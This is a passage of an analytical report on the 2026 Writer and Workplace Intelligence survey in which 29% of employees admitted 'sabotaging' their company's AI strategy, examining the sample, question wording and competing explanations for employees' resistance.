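# The 2026 Writer survey on employees who sabotage workplace AI

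## The survey, its sponsors and its findings

On 7 April 2026 the software company Writer (2026) reported that 29% of the employees in a survey of office workers admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Among Gen Z employees (born from about 1997 to 2012, though definitions vary slightly), the share was 44%. Writer ran the survey with Workplace Intelligence, a research agency. It was their second such survey, and the first, published in March 2025, had found nearly the same overall share, 31%.

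Writer and Workplace Intelligence use "sabotage" for any of several acts that supposedly work against an employer's AI strategy. Writer's examples are entering company information into public AI tools, using tools that the employer has not approved, and refusing to use AI. Someone could do the first two out of enthusiasm for AI, so this report uses "deliberate sabotage" only for acts meant to make an AI project fail or look as if it is failing. The 29% are people who admitted to sabotage in the broad sense, and much of the argument about the survey is over how many of them committed deliberate sabotage.

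### Writer and Workplace Intelligence

May Habib, its chief executive, and Waseem AlShikh founded Writer in San Francisco in 2020. The company sells a platform on which large businesses build and run AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Marketing, sales and other business teams use the agents on their company's documents and data, while the IT department controls what the agents may do. Writer names Accenture, Intuit, Mars, Marriott, Uber and Vanguard among its customers, and says it has raised $326 million at a valuation of $1.9 billion.

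Workplace Intelligence describes itself as an agency for research and "thought leadership", a marketing term for publishing that builds a client's reputation as an authority. It gathers survey data and interviews to help companies, in its words, "tell their workplace story". Its managing partner, Dan Schawbel, commented on the results alongside Habib when they came out. Writer calls the agency independent but was also its client. The South African news site TechCentral reported that Writer commissioned the study and Workplace Intelligence conducted it. Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study* of its work for Writer covers the project.

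Writer has a product to sell to executives worried about the findings. Its own article on the results, *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), also describes the returns that customers get from its platform. This is ordinary practice for a vendor's survey and doesn't make the numbers wrong, but the people who chose the questions, and the word "sabotage", had a commercial interest in the answers.

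### Who answered

The survey ran from 17 December 2025 to 25 January 2026 and covered 2,400 knowledge workers, people whose jobs consist mainly of handling information, usually in an office. Half were C-suite executives, the most senior in a company, such as the chief executive and finance chief. The other 1,200 were employees below that level, and the 29% is a share of that group only.

According to Writer's press release, the respondents worked in the US, the UK, Ireland, the Benelux countries, France and Germany. That makes eight countries, the same number given in *Gen Z workers undermine, sabotage company AI plans*, a note on the survey by the market-research firm EMARKETER. The respondents' employers had from 100 to more than 10,000 staff and came from nearly 30 industries. *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026), the Writer web page that offers the full report for download, gives the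 make-up of the sample. Its list of countries includes Australia, which the press release does not mention.

| Characteristic | Published split of the 2026 sample |
|---|---|
| Seniority | C-suite 50%, managers 25%, individual contributors 25% |
| Generation | Baby boomers 15%, Gen X 31%, millennials 34%, Gen Z 20% |
| Company size | 100–999 staff 42%, 1,000–4,999 staff 33%, 5,000–9,999 staff 12%, 10,000 or more 13% |
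| Department | HR, finance, customer support, legal, marketing and sales, 17% each |

Individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) and managers each make up a quarter of the whole sample. Half of the 1,200 "employees" are therefore managers of some kind, which is not how most readers will have pictured the saboteurs.

Each of the six departments supplied a sixth of the respondents, or about 200 employees if that split excludes executives, as the equivalent split in the first survey did. Few companies employ as many lawyers as salespeople, so the equal shares almost certainly come from a quota. Writer calls these employees non-technical, and the 29% figure doesn't include software developers or IT staff. The split by generation seems to cover executives and employees together, so it doesn't show how many Gen Z employees the 44% is based on.

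To take part, employees had to already use generative AI at work, meaning AI that produces text, images, code or other content on request. Executives only had to work for a company that permits it. Writer reports that 70% of the employees used AI tools for at least 30 minutes a day. Wilkins adds in *Gen Z Sabotaging AI at Work So It Won't Take Their Job*, an article for the news site Futurism, that 28% of employees used AI for more than two hours a day, compared with 64% of executives.

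The 29% is a share of AI users and can't be applied to office workers in general. The survey excluded workers who had refused AI from the start. Respondents who admitted to refusing AI presumably refused only some tools, or refused to use AI only for some tasks.

### What employees admitted

About 350 of the 1,200 employees surveyed, or 29 per cent, reported sabotaging workplace AI. Writer's press release had a headline about layoffs and listed sabotage fifth among six problems facing executives. By the next day, Angelo (2026) had put the sabotage in the headline of a *Fortune* article, *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job*, and called it intentional, a word that Writer had not used in its release.

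Journalists covering the survey also named more acts than the release did. The list that ITPro drew from the results in *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* includes opting out of AI training, ignoring company guidelines on AI, and tampering with performance metrics so that AI tools seem to do badly. Angelo wrote of tampering with performance reviews, probably a slip for "metrics", the word used in the other accounts and in Writer's report of the year before.

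The accounts also differ on low-quality AI output. TechCentral described employees deliberately producing it, whereas Wilkins described them using it in their work and knowingly leaving it unfixed. Only TechCentral's version would clearly be sabotage, since employees might also leave poor output unfixed because they are short of time.

Most of the acts at the top of Writer's list are relatively mild. TechCentral pointed out that much of what Writer counts as sabotage overlaps with shadow AI, the use of AI tools that an employer has not approved. The press release gives a single total for all the acts, from using an unapproved chatbot to refusing to use AI.

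Of the employees who admitted to sabotage, 30% said they did it because they did not want AI to take their job, and 28% said it was because AI had too many security issues. According to Angelo, 26% said that AI diminished their value or creativity, and 26% said that their company had executed its AI strategy badly. ITPro reported that 20% said AI was adding to their workload. These shares add up to more than 100%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one reason.

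These percentages describe the 350 or so people who admitted to sabotage, not the 1,200 who took the survey. Fear for one's job was the most common reason, given by 30% of the 29% who admitted to sabotage, which is about 9% of the employees surveyed, or roughly 100 people. The headline in *Fortune* linked that fear to Gen Z in particular, but the 30% in the article covers people of all ages who admitted to sabotage.

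### What executives said

Of the 1,200 executives, 76% said that employee sabotage posed a serious threat to their company's future. The figure reflects their opinion of the risk, not incidents they had seen.

Seventy-five percent of the executives told Writer and Workplace Intelligence that their company's AI strategy was "more for show" than a guide for anyone inside it. If the 76% who said sabotage seriously threatened their company came from the same group, at least half of the executives must have said both. The two views are easier to reconcile if the executives were thinking of leaked data rather than a thwarted strategy, but the published results don't show which they meant.

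Of the executives, 54% said that adopting AI was tearing their company apart. Only 29% reported a significant return on investment (ROI) from generative AI, meaning what a company gains compared with what it spent. The sabotage figure is coincidentally also 29%, but it describes a different group answering a different question.

Sixty per cent of executives in the survey said they planned to lay off employees who can't or won't use AI. Writer's headline gave the figure as 60% of companies, although the respondents were individual executives. Writer calls the employees at risk "laggards", in contrast to "super-users", who use AI heavily and skilfully. Most executives in the survey said they were trying to cultivate super-users.

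Writer blamed the sabotage on a cycle of lost trust rather than on the workforce: executives announce strategies with little behind them, managers can't guide anyone through the change, leaders fall back on threats, and resistance "becomes the rational response". Habib said that layoffs were "not a viable AI strategy". Wilkins quotes the full report as recommending better AI platforms and partners, more openness about a company's plans for AI, and a role for employees in introducing it. Writer sells the first of these. The other two would require little of a company beyond some candour, but they fit poorly with the plans of the 60%.

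### The 2025 survey and the wording of the question

Writer and Workplace Intelligence had asked about sabotage in one earlier survey, which ran from 29 November to 24 December 2024. Writer's press release for it was *68% of C-suite Say AI Adoption Has Caused Division at Their Company* (2025). The survey covered 800 executives and 800 employees in the US. As in the 2026 survey, employees had to be using generative AI at work, and executives had to work for a company that permits it. Thirty-one per cent of the employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. The release gives a figure of 41% for Gen Z, but the full report sometimes gives that figure for millennials and Gen Z combined.

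Writer's earlier release put the result under the heading "employee retaliation" and gave one example, refusing to use AI tools or their output. The 2026 release used the heading "employee sabotage", and its first example was putting company information into public tools. The overall percentages are two points apart, but readers of the two releases could easily form different ideas of what the employees had done.

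The two-point difference does not show a decline, because the two surveys covered different groups. The first was limited to the United States, while the second also included seven European countries. According to Writer's *Generative AI adoption in the enterprise* (2025), the full report on the first survey, its companies came from four broad industries, compared with nearly 30 in the second. The mix of departments also changed. These differences also affect the comparison of executives' answers, which changed much more. The share who said AI was tearing their company apart rose from 42% to 54%. Some of that rise may be real, and some may come from asking different people in different countries.

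Writer does not print the question behind the 29% in its press release, its article on the results or the download page, and the journalists who drew on the full 2026 report did not quote it. The article does print other survey questions as chart headings, including one about why people use unapproved AI tools. The full report on the 2025 survey includes the follow-up question, "What are the main reasons you're working against your company's generative AI strategy?", but not the question that decided who would be asked it. Having the missing questions would help in judging both surveys.

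The follow-up suggests that people who reached it in 2025 saw the phrase "working against", but we don't know which earlier answers led them there. They may have answered yes to a question containing the word "sabotage", in which case the 29% would be people who see themselves as opposing their employer's plans. Or Writer and Workplace Intelligence may have shown them a list of acts and counted everyone who ticked at least one. The 29% could then include a salesperson who pasted a client's email into ChatGPT to answer it faster and had no idea this counted as sabotage.

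## Four explanations of the result

Commentators have explained the 29% in four main ways. Some blame executives who bought AI tools without a real plan for them. Others say that employees are protecting their jobs and have good reason to. A few reporters and consultants doubt that most of the acts count as sabotage. A few chief executives say that some people will not adapt and have to leave. The explanations overlap, and few commentators rely on only one.

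### Failed management

In *The AI leadership reckoning is here*, a February commentary for *Fortune* published before the survey, May Habib (2026) wrote that three years of heavy spending on AI had left most organisations working as before, only faster. She blamed leaders' habits rather than the technology. Executives rise by managing more people and more layers of approval, she argued, so they ask how AI could speed up a step but seldom whether the company needs it. She recommended removing from a job every task that an AI agent can do, then rebuilding the job around setting direction, exercising judgement and answering for the result.

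She was more specific at the TED AI conference, where, according to VentureBeat's *AI is tearing companies apart*, she said that companies had treated generative AI like earlier software and left it to the IT department. In Habib's view, only a business team's leaders can decide which parts of its work should disappear. If they skip that decision, employees are presumably told to use a tool that nobody has fitted to their jobs.

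Discussing the first survey, Writer's chief strategy officer, Kevin Chung, told Lichtenberg (2025), in *This CEO laid off nearly 80% of his staff*, that employees were under pressure to get the technology right, received tools that didn't work, and grew frustrated enough to find their own. He said they were not afraid of the technology. In the 2026 survey, though, fear for one's job narrowly came first among the reasons for sabotage.

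Writer reports that 64% of the chief executives it surveyed feared for their own jobs if they failed to lead their company through the shift to AI. UC Today's *44% of Gen Z Workers Are Sabotaging Your Enterprise AI Rollout* (2026) argues that this fear leads companies to deploy tools first and leave staff to work out what they are for. On this account, employees object to the rollout rather than to AI itself. Part of UC Today's evidence is that 80% of Gen Z respondents trust AI more than their manager, but Writer limits that finding to certain tasks, such as performance feedback and career advice.

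Sue Duris, a customer experience consultant, criticizes executives more than Habib does. In *When Fear of AI Displacement Becomes Self-Fulfilling*, she describes a loop in which employees resist AI because they expect it to replace them, executives respond by threatening to replace those who resist, and the threat persuades even undecided employees that they were right to worry. In Writer's survey, 77% of executives said that employees who refuse to become proficient in AI would not be considered for promotion or leadership roles. Duris thinks companies that make such threats also lose useful information, because resistance tends to appear where managers have explained least and set the fewest rules. She recommends that companies ask what an objection reveals about the deployment before trying to overcome it.

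Duris advises managers to tell each employee specifically which tasks AI will take over, which will remain theirs, and what the company will spend on helping them through the change. She also cites a less familiar result from Writer's survey, that 77% of the employees already champion AI or could come to do so. She concludes that the resisters and the potential champions are often the same people, and that whether they resist or support AI depends on whether their employer let them help design the system.

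Susan Annunzio, who runs a leadership consultancy and teaches at the Chicago Booth business school, gives the broadest explanation in the school's *The AI Leadership Mandate*, written with Nicole Yelsey and Tim Seabrook. They deny that workers' attitudes are the problem and treat the sabotage figure as one sign of a wider loss of trust, citing Gallup polling in which only a fifth of people trusted their organisation's leaders. They say that earlier corporate transformations often failed for similar reasons, because leaders communicated badly, spent too little on people and silenced dissent. One executive they cite told the consultancy McKinsey that companies might need to spend as much as $5 on people for every $1 on technology. However, Stoller (2026), in *This tech CEO fired 80% of his workforce over AI resistance*, reports a Deloitte study in which executives put 93% of their AI budget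 into technology and 7% into helping staff adopt it.

Dan Schawbel of Workplace Intelligence shares responsibility for the survey report and its advice to companies. His own comments at publication focused more on what employees lose by holding back than on blame. He said super-users were around three times as likely as slow adopters to have received both a promotion and a pay rise in the past year, and that they saved nearly nine hours a week with AI, compared with two for slow adopters. TechCentral objected that the survey had not shown that AI use led to the promotions. Ambitious employees may be quicker to get promoted and to adopt AI.

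Advisers to human-resources departments mostly agree with Habib. In *Are your workers actively sabotaging your AI rollout?* (Smith, 2026), Brent Dul of the recruitment company Randstad Canada said that employees can't buy into AI they believe is there to replace them, and that employers have to prove otherwise by retraining people. Aram Arslanian, who runs a leadership firm in Vancouver, said in the same article that companies go straight to training before their staff have accepted that anything needs to change. He estimates that about 60% of any workforce is neutral about a big change and watches what everyone else does. If many people are resisting, managers probably haven't had the right conversations with that 60%.

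A survey by the research firm Gartner lends this some support. Gartner (2025) reported that 37% of employees did not use AI available to them because their co-workers weren't using it. Gartner said executives were wrong to blame disappointing results on workers' resistance, and that the underlying cause was often the executives' own rush to introduce AI without considering the workforce.

Less than a year later, Gartner itself predicted that resistance would keep companies from properly recovering about half of their AI spending up to 2028, according to 이 (2026), in *“일부러 AI 못 쓰는 척해요”... 전세계 직장인들 사이서 확산 중인 ‘AI 사보타주’*, an article for the South Korean news site Insight. Gartner still holds employers responsible, advising them to explain how roles will change, train people for their particular jobs, and involve them in setting new methods and performance standards. It had earlier denied that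 resistance was the obstacle, and now seems to treat it as an obstacle that managers create.

Like Writer, the consultants Duris, Annunzio and Arslanian have reason to prefer an explanation that points to a problem clients can pay to fix, but their explanation may still be right.

### Self-defence

Joe Wilkins of Futurism doubts that honesty would win many employees over. He argues that they have almost no control over how executives run their firms and much to lose. Losing a job to automation can delay buying a home, lower a person's lifetime earnings and even reduce their chances of marrying. He writes that workers therefore have rational grounds to resist, especially if AI is advancing as fast as executives claim. Executives' promises of savings from automation support his argument, because they give staff more reason to obstruct it.

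This is a problem for anyone who recommends openness, because disclosing an employer's plans reassures people only if the plans are reassuring. In Writer's press release, 69% of executives say their company is making layoffs because of AI. Writer's article of the same day describes the layoffs as planned, which would hardly comfort employees. Woollacott (2026), in *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments*, reports Gartner research indicating that companies fund many AI initiatives by cutting staff. An employee who learned this about their own company might well resist harder. Duris partly agrees with Wilkins, and calls resistance out of fear "rational self-protection" when leaders threaten people's jobs. But she thinks companies could choose to behave differently, while Wilkins doubts that they will.

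Dean Furman, whose firm trains South African companies to use AI, told TechCentral about an everyday form of this resistance. An executive is delighted to hear that a two-day task now takes 20 minutes, but the employee who does it would rather the executive didn't find out, because the job then looks less valuable. Executives who don't use AI themselves rarely notice, since they don't know how long the task should take now. Furman finds this reluctance mostly in companies whose staff regard the leaders as ruthless, and he says that resistance isn't the norm in South Africa.

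Furman explains the behaviour without defending it. He counts the hidden hours as a cost to the business and wants executives to learn enough about AI to spot them. Still, his example, which isn't on Writer's list, fits Wilkins's argument better than most of the acts that are. The employee uses AI, finishes early and hands the work in on the old schedule, and might honestly answer no to a question about sabotage. Gartner's classification comes closer to covering this behaviour. 이 describes one of its three types of AI sabotage as pretending to go along with AI, and to be clumsy with it, while working in the old way.

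Economists call a closely related habit the ratchet effect. *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (2016), a discussion paper from the research institute IZA, applies the term to workers whose pay depends on their productivity and who hold back because they expect their employer to respond to high output by demanding more. Most office workers are salaried, so the match with Furman's case is loose, but their reasoning is much the same. Someone who produces a report in 20 minutes on Monday can expect to be asked for several on Tuesday.

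Machine-breaking and slow working have a long history as bargaining tactics. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, described much of the wrecking in eighteenth- and early nineteenth-century Britain as "collective bargaining by riot". In his account, workers with no special hostility to machines smashed them to win better wages, and sometimes succeeded. St. John (1998), in *A Study of the Problem of Work Effort in British Industry*, found that many workers between 1850 and 1920 deliberately produced less than they could, partly to protect their rates of pay and their jobs. In shoe factories, workers ran new machines more slowly than they could have, with their union's support. Complaints about this grew even after employers defeated the union in a nationwide lock-out in 1895.

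Furman's employee resembles the shoe workers more than the machine-breakers, but the shoe workers had a union. A person who hides a time saving may protect one job for a while, but can't use the saving to bargain because the employer doesn't know it exists. South Korean metalworkers have bargained openly. On 27 November 2026, their union and an employers' association signed an agreement that requires companies to notify the union before bringing AI into members' work processes or personnel management. If the union asks, the two sides must also review the effects on employment and working conditions, and agree on protections for jobs, training, safety and personal data before the AI is introduced. This gives the metalworkers much more control than Wilkins thinks most workers have.

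The usual reply to all this is that resistance backfires. Angelo called it ironic that workers who refuse AI out of fear for their jobs are more exposed to layoffs than those who embrace it, and Schawbel's figures on promotions support this. The reply is strongest against open refusal and weaker against the case of Furman's employee, who uses AI but keeps quiet about the results. It also leaves out the difference between one worker's interests and everyone's. Each employee who reveals a time saving may earn a promotion, but together they show their employer how few workers it needs.

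### The wrong label

TechCentral objects to the word "sabotage". Employees who avoid an AI tool because it invents facts, misrepresents its sources or exposes confidential data may see themselves as careful. Others use ChatGPT or Claude without permission because the approved tool is slower, less capable or not yet available. TechCentral accepts that this shadow AI is a security risk, but says many of these employees are just doing their work while their employer's purchasing and risk procedures catch up.

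Charles Radclyffe, founder of the software company EA Global AI, made a similar argument in comments to ITPro. He said employers spent decades asking people to behave like robots, by filling in forms and moving data between systems, and are now surprised that people push back when real robots can do the job. When staff avoid a tool or use something else, he takes it as a sign that either the technology is unfit for its purpose or the incentives are wrong. Adam Gaca of the technology consultancy Future Processing blames vague instructions. He said companies encourage people to use AI more without making clear where it helps or how they will evaluate the work, so employees naturally work around the official setup.

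Radclyffe claims that people use other tools because the approved ones are poor, which does suggest that "sabotage" is the wrong word. Radclyffe also claims that pushing back is a rational response to the way companies introduce AI. That may be true, but someone who obstructs a project for good reasons is still obstructing it. Duris extends the objection to deliberately poor output, which she includes among acts that aren't attempts to destroy anything. But "sabotage" seems the right word when an employee spoils the output on purpose to make AI look bad.

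Some people who call shadow AI sabotage understand why employees use it. Chung says "the sabotage kicks in" when frustrated employees decide to work something out for themselves, which leads to the shadow use of technology that companies don't want. Gartner also classifies shadow AI as a type of sabotage, along with distorting prompts or leaving out data to spoil the results. An executive responsible for clients' data might understandably care more about a leak than about the motive behind it. In Writer's survey, 67% of executives believed that an employee's use of an unapproved tool had already caused a leak or security breach at their company.

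How a company should respond depends on the employee's motive. An employee who pastes a contract into a public chatbot to save an hour needs a better tool or a clear rule, and may be one of the company's keenest AI users. A manager who used Writer's definition to identify and remove saboteurs could dismiss the people the company hopes to turn into super-users.

TechCentral's argument doesn't cover employees who tamper with performance metrics, and it covers those who refuse to use AI only if they refused out of caution. Even if it accounts for the rest of the 29%, some deliberate sabotage would still need one of the other explanations.

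### Unwillingness to adapt

Eric Vaughan, chief executive of the software company IgniteTech, has argued in public for replacing people who won't adopt AI. According to Lichtenberg, Vaughan became convinced in early 2023 that generative AI threatened the existence of every technology company, and later came to believe it threatened every company. He told his staff that everything would now revolve around AI. IgniteTech paid for AI tools and courses, brought in outside experts and set aside every Monday for AI projects. On Mondays nobody, including sales and marketing staff as well as engineers, could take customer calls or work on budgets. Vaughan put the cost at 20% of payroll.

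By Vaughan's account, some employees flatly refused and others went as far as sabotage. IgniteTech replaced nearly 80% of its staff within a year. Vaughan reasons that a company can teach skills but can't make people believe in what it is doing, and that training is wasted on people who don't. "Changing minds was harder than adding skills," he told Lichtenberg. He therefore hired "AI innovation specialists" who were already convinced, in departments from finance to marketing. He also thinks a company has no time to wait for doubters, and said in early 2026 that even IgniteTech was only managing not to be overtaken.

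His position has hardened. In August 2025 he said he would replace 80% of staff again but did not recommend it to anyone else. At a *Fortune* conference in June 2026 he said that, given another chance, he would have started with the replacements. Stoller also quotes him as doubting that any amount of training can fix a team that doesn't believe in the company's mission.

Joshua Wöhle, whose company Mindstone trains employees to use AI, holds a gentler version of this view. He told Lichtenberg that AI is moving so fast that it can be kinder to force people through the change, or even to dismiss those who resist. Wöhle used to hope he could get workers to love learning, but after training thousands of them he concluded that most people hate it and avoid it if they can. He doesn't entirely blame them for doubting AI, since the technology industry had made similar promises about blockchain. He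 also prefers retraining staff to replacing them with AI, so he agrees with Vaughan only about those who resist the change.

Some of management's critics partly concede this point. Arslanian distinguishes employees who challenge a project with detailed questions from "detractors", who cause chaos and probably shouldn't stay. Furman has met lawyers and actuaries who can't accept, after all their training, that AI could match them. Habib calls a similar problem "productivity anchoring", in which people cling to the hard way of doing a task because their self-worth depends on it, even when AI does it better. She wants leaders to respond by creating new ways for people to advance. In the same talk, she said that the first rungs of the career ladder were disappearing and that she knew this because Writer was automating them, which illustrates Wilkins's argument well.

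Vaughan's experience counts somewhat against Habib's view, because he did some of what she asks. He led the change himself and spent heavily on it, but still met refusal. Habib could reply that training people isn't the same as involving them. Vaughan's account doesn't suggest that employees had much say in what the company would do with AI, and Arslanian would probably say that he had skipped persuading them that a change was necessary. China Widener, a vice chair of Deloitte who spoke at the same conference as Vaughan, stressed that companies are asking a lot of employees, who have to give up methods that worked for 10 or 20 years while learning new ones.

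At IgniteTech, technical staff were the most reluctant and raised concerns about what AI couldn't do, while people in marketing and sales were enthusiastic. Vaughan thought the technical staff were failing to look at the possibilities. But generative AI was far weaker in early 2023 than it is now, and engineers were well placed to see its faults. Some of them may have been right about the tools they had, even if Vaughan was right about where the technology was going.

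### Where the explanations part

TechCentral's argument depends most on what Writer counted as sabotage. If most of the employees in the 29% used unapproved tools to get their work done, the other explanations have far fewer people to account for. If most refused to use AI or falsified results, the word "sabotage" is fair and the remaining question is why they did it.

Few of the commentators discuss how well Writer measured sabotage. Wilkins, Duris and UC Today all repeat the 29% figure without qualification, while TechCentral warns that the survey's figures are self-reported. Habib's criticism of executives would still hold if the figure were much lower, but the claim that sabotage threatens a company's future might not.

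Each explanation also implies that different people will resist. If bad management is the cause, resistance should vary from one company to the next, as Furman says it does. If employees are defending themselves, it should be strongest among those whose work AI can most easily take over, which could include many young people in junior jobs. Vaughan's account suggests that resisters are attached to skills they have practised for years, which fits poorly with the 44% figure for Gen Z, if that figure is sound. But the figure may just reflect young employees using more unapproved tools. Writer's survey can't test Vaughan's claim about engineers because it left out technical staff.

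Habib and Wilkins disagree less about employees' motives than they seem to. Both accept that employees fear for their jobs, but they differ over how far an employer can honestly relieve that fear. It would help to know whether the fearful employees work at the companies that are cutting staff.

Seeing which remedies work would also help to tell the explanations apart. If better company-approved tools end most of the behaviour, "sabotage" was probably the wrong label. If people keep resisting at a company that has given them good tools, involved them and ruled out layoffs, Vaughan has a strong case. Gartner says that AI use rises by up to 24% when employees understand their future role and feel confident of their work's value. Habib and Duris would expect that, but so would Wilkins, since the confident employees may be the ones whose jobs are safe.

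## Whether the acts counted are sabotage

Researchers who study organisations generally use "sabotage" to mean intentionally damaging a company or obstructing its work, which excludes mistakes and carelessness. At the American company Omega Engineering, for example, a systems administrator crashed the main server and stole the backup files, which halted production and cost the company about $10 million.

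Sabotage can be much quieter than that. *Knowledge sabotage as an extreme form of counterproductive knowledge behavior* (2019) analyses 177 incidents in which employees deliberately gave colleagues wrong information or hid critical information they knew the colleagues needed. In *Reasons for Employee Sabotage in the Workplace*, Giacalone and Rosenfeld (1987) asked unionised factory workers how far they could justify slowdowns, destructiveness, dishonesty and causing chaos. Workers who accepted many reasons for sabotage were more willing than the others to justify all of these methods except dishonesty. The study covered one factory in the 1980s, but if office workers are similar, some who would willingly delay using AI would still be unwilling to falsify figures about it.

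"Slowdowns" would cover Furman's employee, who hides how much time AI saves. But several acts on Writer's list would be hard to count as sabotage under any definition based on intent.

Workforce, a human-resources publication, uses "sabotage" more broadly, to include managers who agree to a plan they don't intend to carry out. It suggests that employees who actively resist a change could also count as saboteurs. By that standard, refusing to use AI might be sabotage, but using ChatGPT without permission still wouldn't be, because the employee has accepted the change and is only using an unapproved tool.

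Undermining a company's AI strategy is sabotage only if employees mean to do it. Writer could reply that it is counting sabotage of the strategy, not of AI itself, and staff do undermine the strategy when they use a different chatbot from the one their company pays for. But they may not intend to.

### Which acts show intent

The report on the first survey, published in 2025, gives the fullest breakdown of the acts. Writer listed three as the top ways workers were "retaliating" and put four more in a single sentence about "1 out of 10 workers". The last column below is a judgement based on how Writer worded each act.

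| Act | Share in the 2025 report | Intent to make AI fail |
|---|---|---|
| Entering company information into an unapproved AI tool | 27% | Unlikely |
| Using AI tools that the employer does not permit | 20% | Unlikely |
| Knowing of an AI security leak and not reporting it | 16% | Unlikely |
| Refusing to use AI tools or their output | Part of "1 out of 10" | Possible |
| Refusing to take AI training | Part of "1 out of 10" | Possible |
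| Intentionally producing low-quality output | Part of "1 out of 10" | Shown |
| Tampering with performance metrics so that AI seems to do badly | Part of "1 out of 10" | Shown |

Someone who pastes a client list into ChatGPT presumably wants ChatGPT to do something useful with it. That may be reckless, but it is an unlikely way to try to make AI fail. An employee could leak data on purpose to discredit an AI project, but the plan would depend on the company blaming the AI rather than the employee.

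Keeping quiet about a leak is closer to sabotage, because the company needs the information and the employee probably knows that. It could qualify as knowledge sabotage as the 2019 paper defines it. But the silence doesn't harm the AI project. It would protect an employee who had caused the leak, but someone who wanted the project cancelled would have a strong reason to report it.

Refusal is harder to classify. An employee might refuse a tool in order to deprive the project of users, because the tool makes mistakes, or because the old method is quicker. Someone might likewise skip a training course in protest or because they had a busy week.

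Only tampering with metrics and intentionally producing poor output are clearly deliberate sabotage from their descriptions alone. Writer's wording states the purpose of the tampering and nearly does so for the poor output, though Wilkins's milder description of the latter for 2026 would not meet that standard.

Journalists have disagreed about which acts are serious. ITPro wrote that workers uploaded sensitive data to unapproved tools only in "extreme cases", although entering company information into such tools was the most common act in the 2025 report. An article from the business magazine Inc., republished by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, called the same act "low-level sabotage". TechRepublic described the entire 31% from the first survey as employees who refused to use AI tools or their output, but in Writer's own breakdown, at most about one in ten employees refused.

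### Adding up the 2025 figures

Writer doesn't say what the 27%, 20% and 16% are percentages of. The Star treats them as shares of all 800 employees in the first survey, which is probably right. If they were shares of the roughly 248 who admitted to sabotage, they would add up to only 63%, so at least 37% of the saboteurs would have done none of the three acts. The other four acts could barely account for those people, and only if almost nobody had committed more than one act. That is hard to believe, because anyone who enters information into an unapproved tool is also using an unapproved tool.

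The same overlap makes the figures look odd even as shares of all employees. Only 20% said they used forbidden tools, while 27% said they put company information into unapproved ones, although the first group should be at least as large as the second. At least 7% of employees therefore admitted to putting information into unapproved tools but not to using forbidden ones. Perhaps some had tried a tool once and stopped, and others may distinguish between unapproved and banned tools.

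Writer's sentence about "1 out of 10 workers" is also ambiguous. Writer may have meant that one in ten employees did each of the four acts, counted separately, or that one in ten did at least one of them. Virtualization Review's *Enterprise AI Survey Shows Divisions, Tension & Sabotage* repeated the sentence without clarifying it. The Star took the figure as a total for what it called dramatic actions, and the "or" in Writer's sentence supports that reading.

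The two readings give different estimates of deliberate sabotage. If one in ten is the total for all the acts, it covers about 80 people, some of whom had only refused tools or training, so fewer than a third of the 248 admitted saboteurs would have spoiled output or falsified metrics. If one in ten did each act, between about 80 and 160 people would have done at least one of those two things, depending on how many did both, and deliberate sabotage could account for nearly two thirds of the 248.

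Another answer in the 2025 report points towards the lower end. Writer found that 90% of employees were optimistic about their company's approach to generative AI, which leaves about 80 of the 800 who were not. Even if all 80 were among the 248 saboteurs, the other 168, or about two thirds, were optimistic. It is easy to claim optimism in a survey, and a person can like an employer's general approach while resenting one tool. Still, it would be strange for so many people to be optimistic about an approach they were trying to undermine.

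It's also unclear how many of the employees counted as saboteurs knew their company had an AI strategy. Only 57% of employees said their company had one for generative AI, compared with 89% of executives. If all the saboteurs came from that 57%, more than half of the employees who knew of a strategy were working against it. More likely, some of the saboteurs had broken a rule about AI tools without thinking about strategy.

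### Why 35% is more than 29%

Writer doesn't give a similar breakdown in its press release, article or download page for the 2026 survey. It does report that 35% of employees had entered proprietary information into public AI tools, which is one of the acts counted, but it gives that figure in a passage about security, not the one about sabotage.

The 35% of employees who put proprietary information into public tools is hard to reconcile with the 29% counted as saboteurs. Entering company information into public tools is the first example of sabotage in Writer's press release, so everyone who did it should be in the 29%. Of 1,200 employees, 35% is 420 people and 29% is 348, so at least 72 people did this without being counted as saboteurs. Rounding could change that minimum by about a dozen in either direction.

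Probably well over 72 people put proprietary information into a public tool without being counted in the 29%, since some of the 348 who were counted must have qualified by refusing AI or spoiling its output instead. If only half of the 348 had put proprietary information into a public tool, the number left out would be 246.

Writer therefore can't have reached 29% by counting everyone who had done one of the acts in its press release. Employees probably had to accept the label of sabotage, either by answering yes to a question about it or by picking out the acts they had done to work against the strategy. Many people who had used a public chatbot to get through their work would have answered no, so the same upload could count as sabotage for one person and not for another.

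The phrase "working against" in the 2025 follow-up question fits either possibility. So does the wording in Allwork.Space's *69% of Companies Are Cutting Jobs for AI* (2026), which describes the 29% as employees who say they have "actively worked against" the strategy in some way, but Allwork.Space may have been paraphrasing the press release.

Another possible explanation is that the two questions covered different tools. A company can approve a public tool, and an employee who puts proprietary information into it may be breaking no rule. The sabotage question may have been about unapproved tools, like those on the 2025 report's list, and the press release may have loosely called them public. If so, Writer could still have counted everyone who ticked an item on a list.

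If employees did have to accept the label, TechCentral's objection is weaker. The 29% would leave out many people who used shadow AI just to get their work done, and would include only those who saw some of their own behaviour as working against their employer. But even they may not have wanted the project to fail. An employee who had read and ignored a warning about unapproved tools might honestly answer yes, and the optimism of so many saboteurs in the first survey suggests that some people did.

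### How common shadow AI is

The best independent evidence comes from a much larger academic survey. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, a period that overlapped with Writer's first survey. The sample included 32,352 workers, according to the University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*. The sampling was representative, although people over 65 were slightly under-represented in eight countries. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG partly funded the research, but the university team conducted it independently.

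In the full report, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 48% of employees who use AI at work had uploaded company information, such as financial, sales or customer data, to a public AI tool. Some had done so only rarely, but 34% did it at least sometimes. If this counted as sabotage, nearly half of employees who use AI would be saboteurs, far more than the 29% Writer counted for all its acts together. The comparison is rough, because the Melbourne and KPMG survey included many emerging economies, where employees use AI more. Gillespie and colleagues describe the behaviour as complacent and inappropriate, which seems more accurate than calling it sabotage.

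Employees were most likely to upload company information where their employer had rules against it or about it:

| Employer's policy on generative AI, as employees reported it | Had uploaded company information to a public AI tool |
|---|---|
| Ban | 67% |
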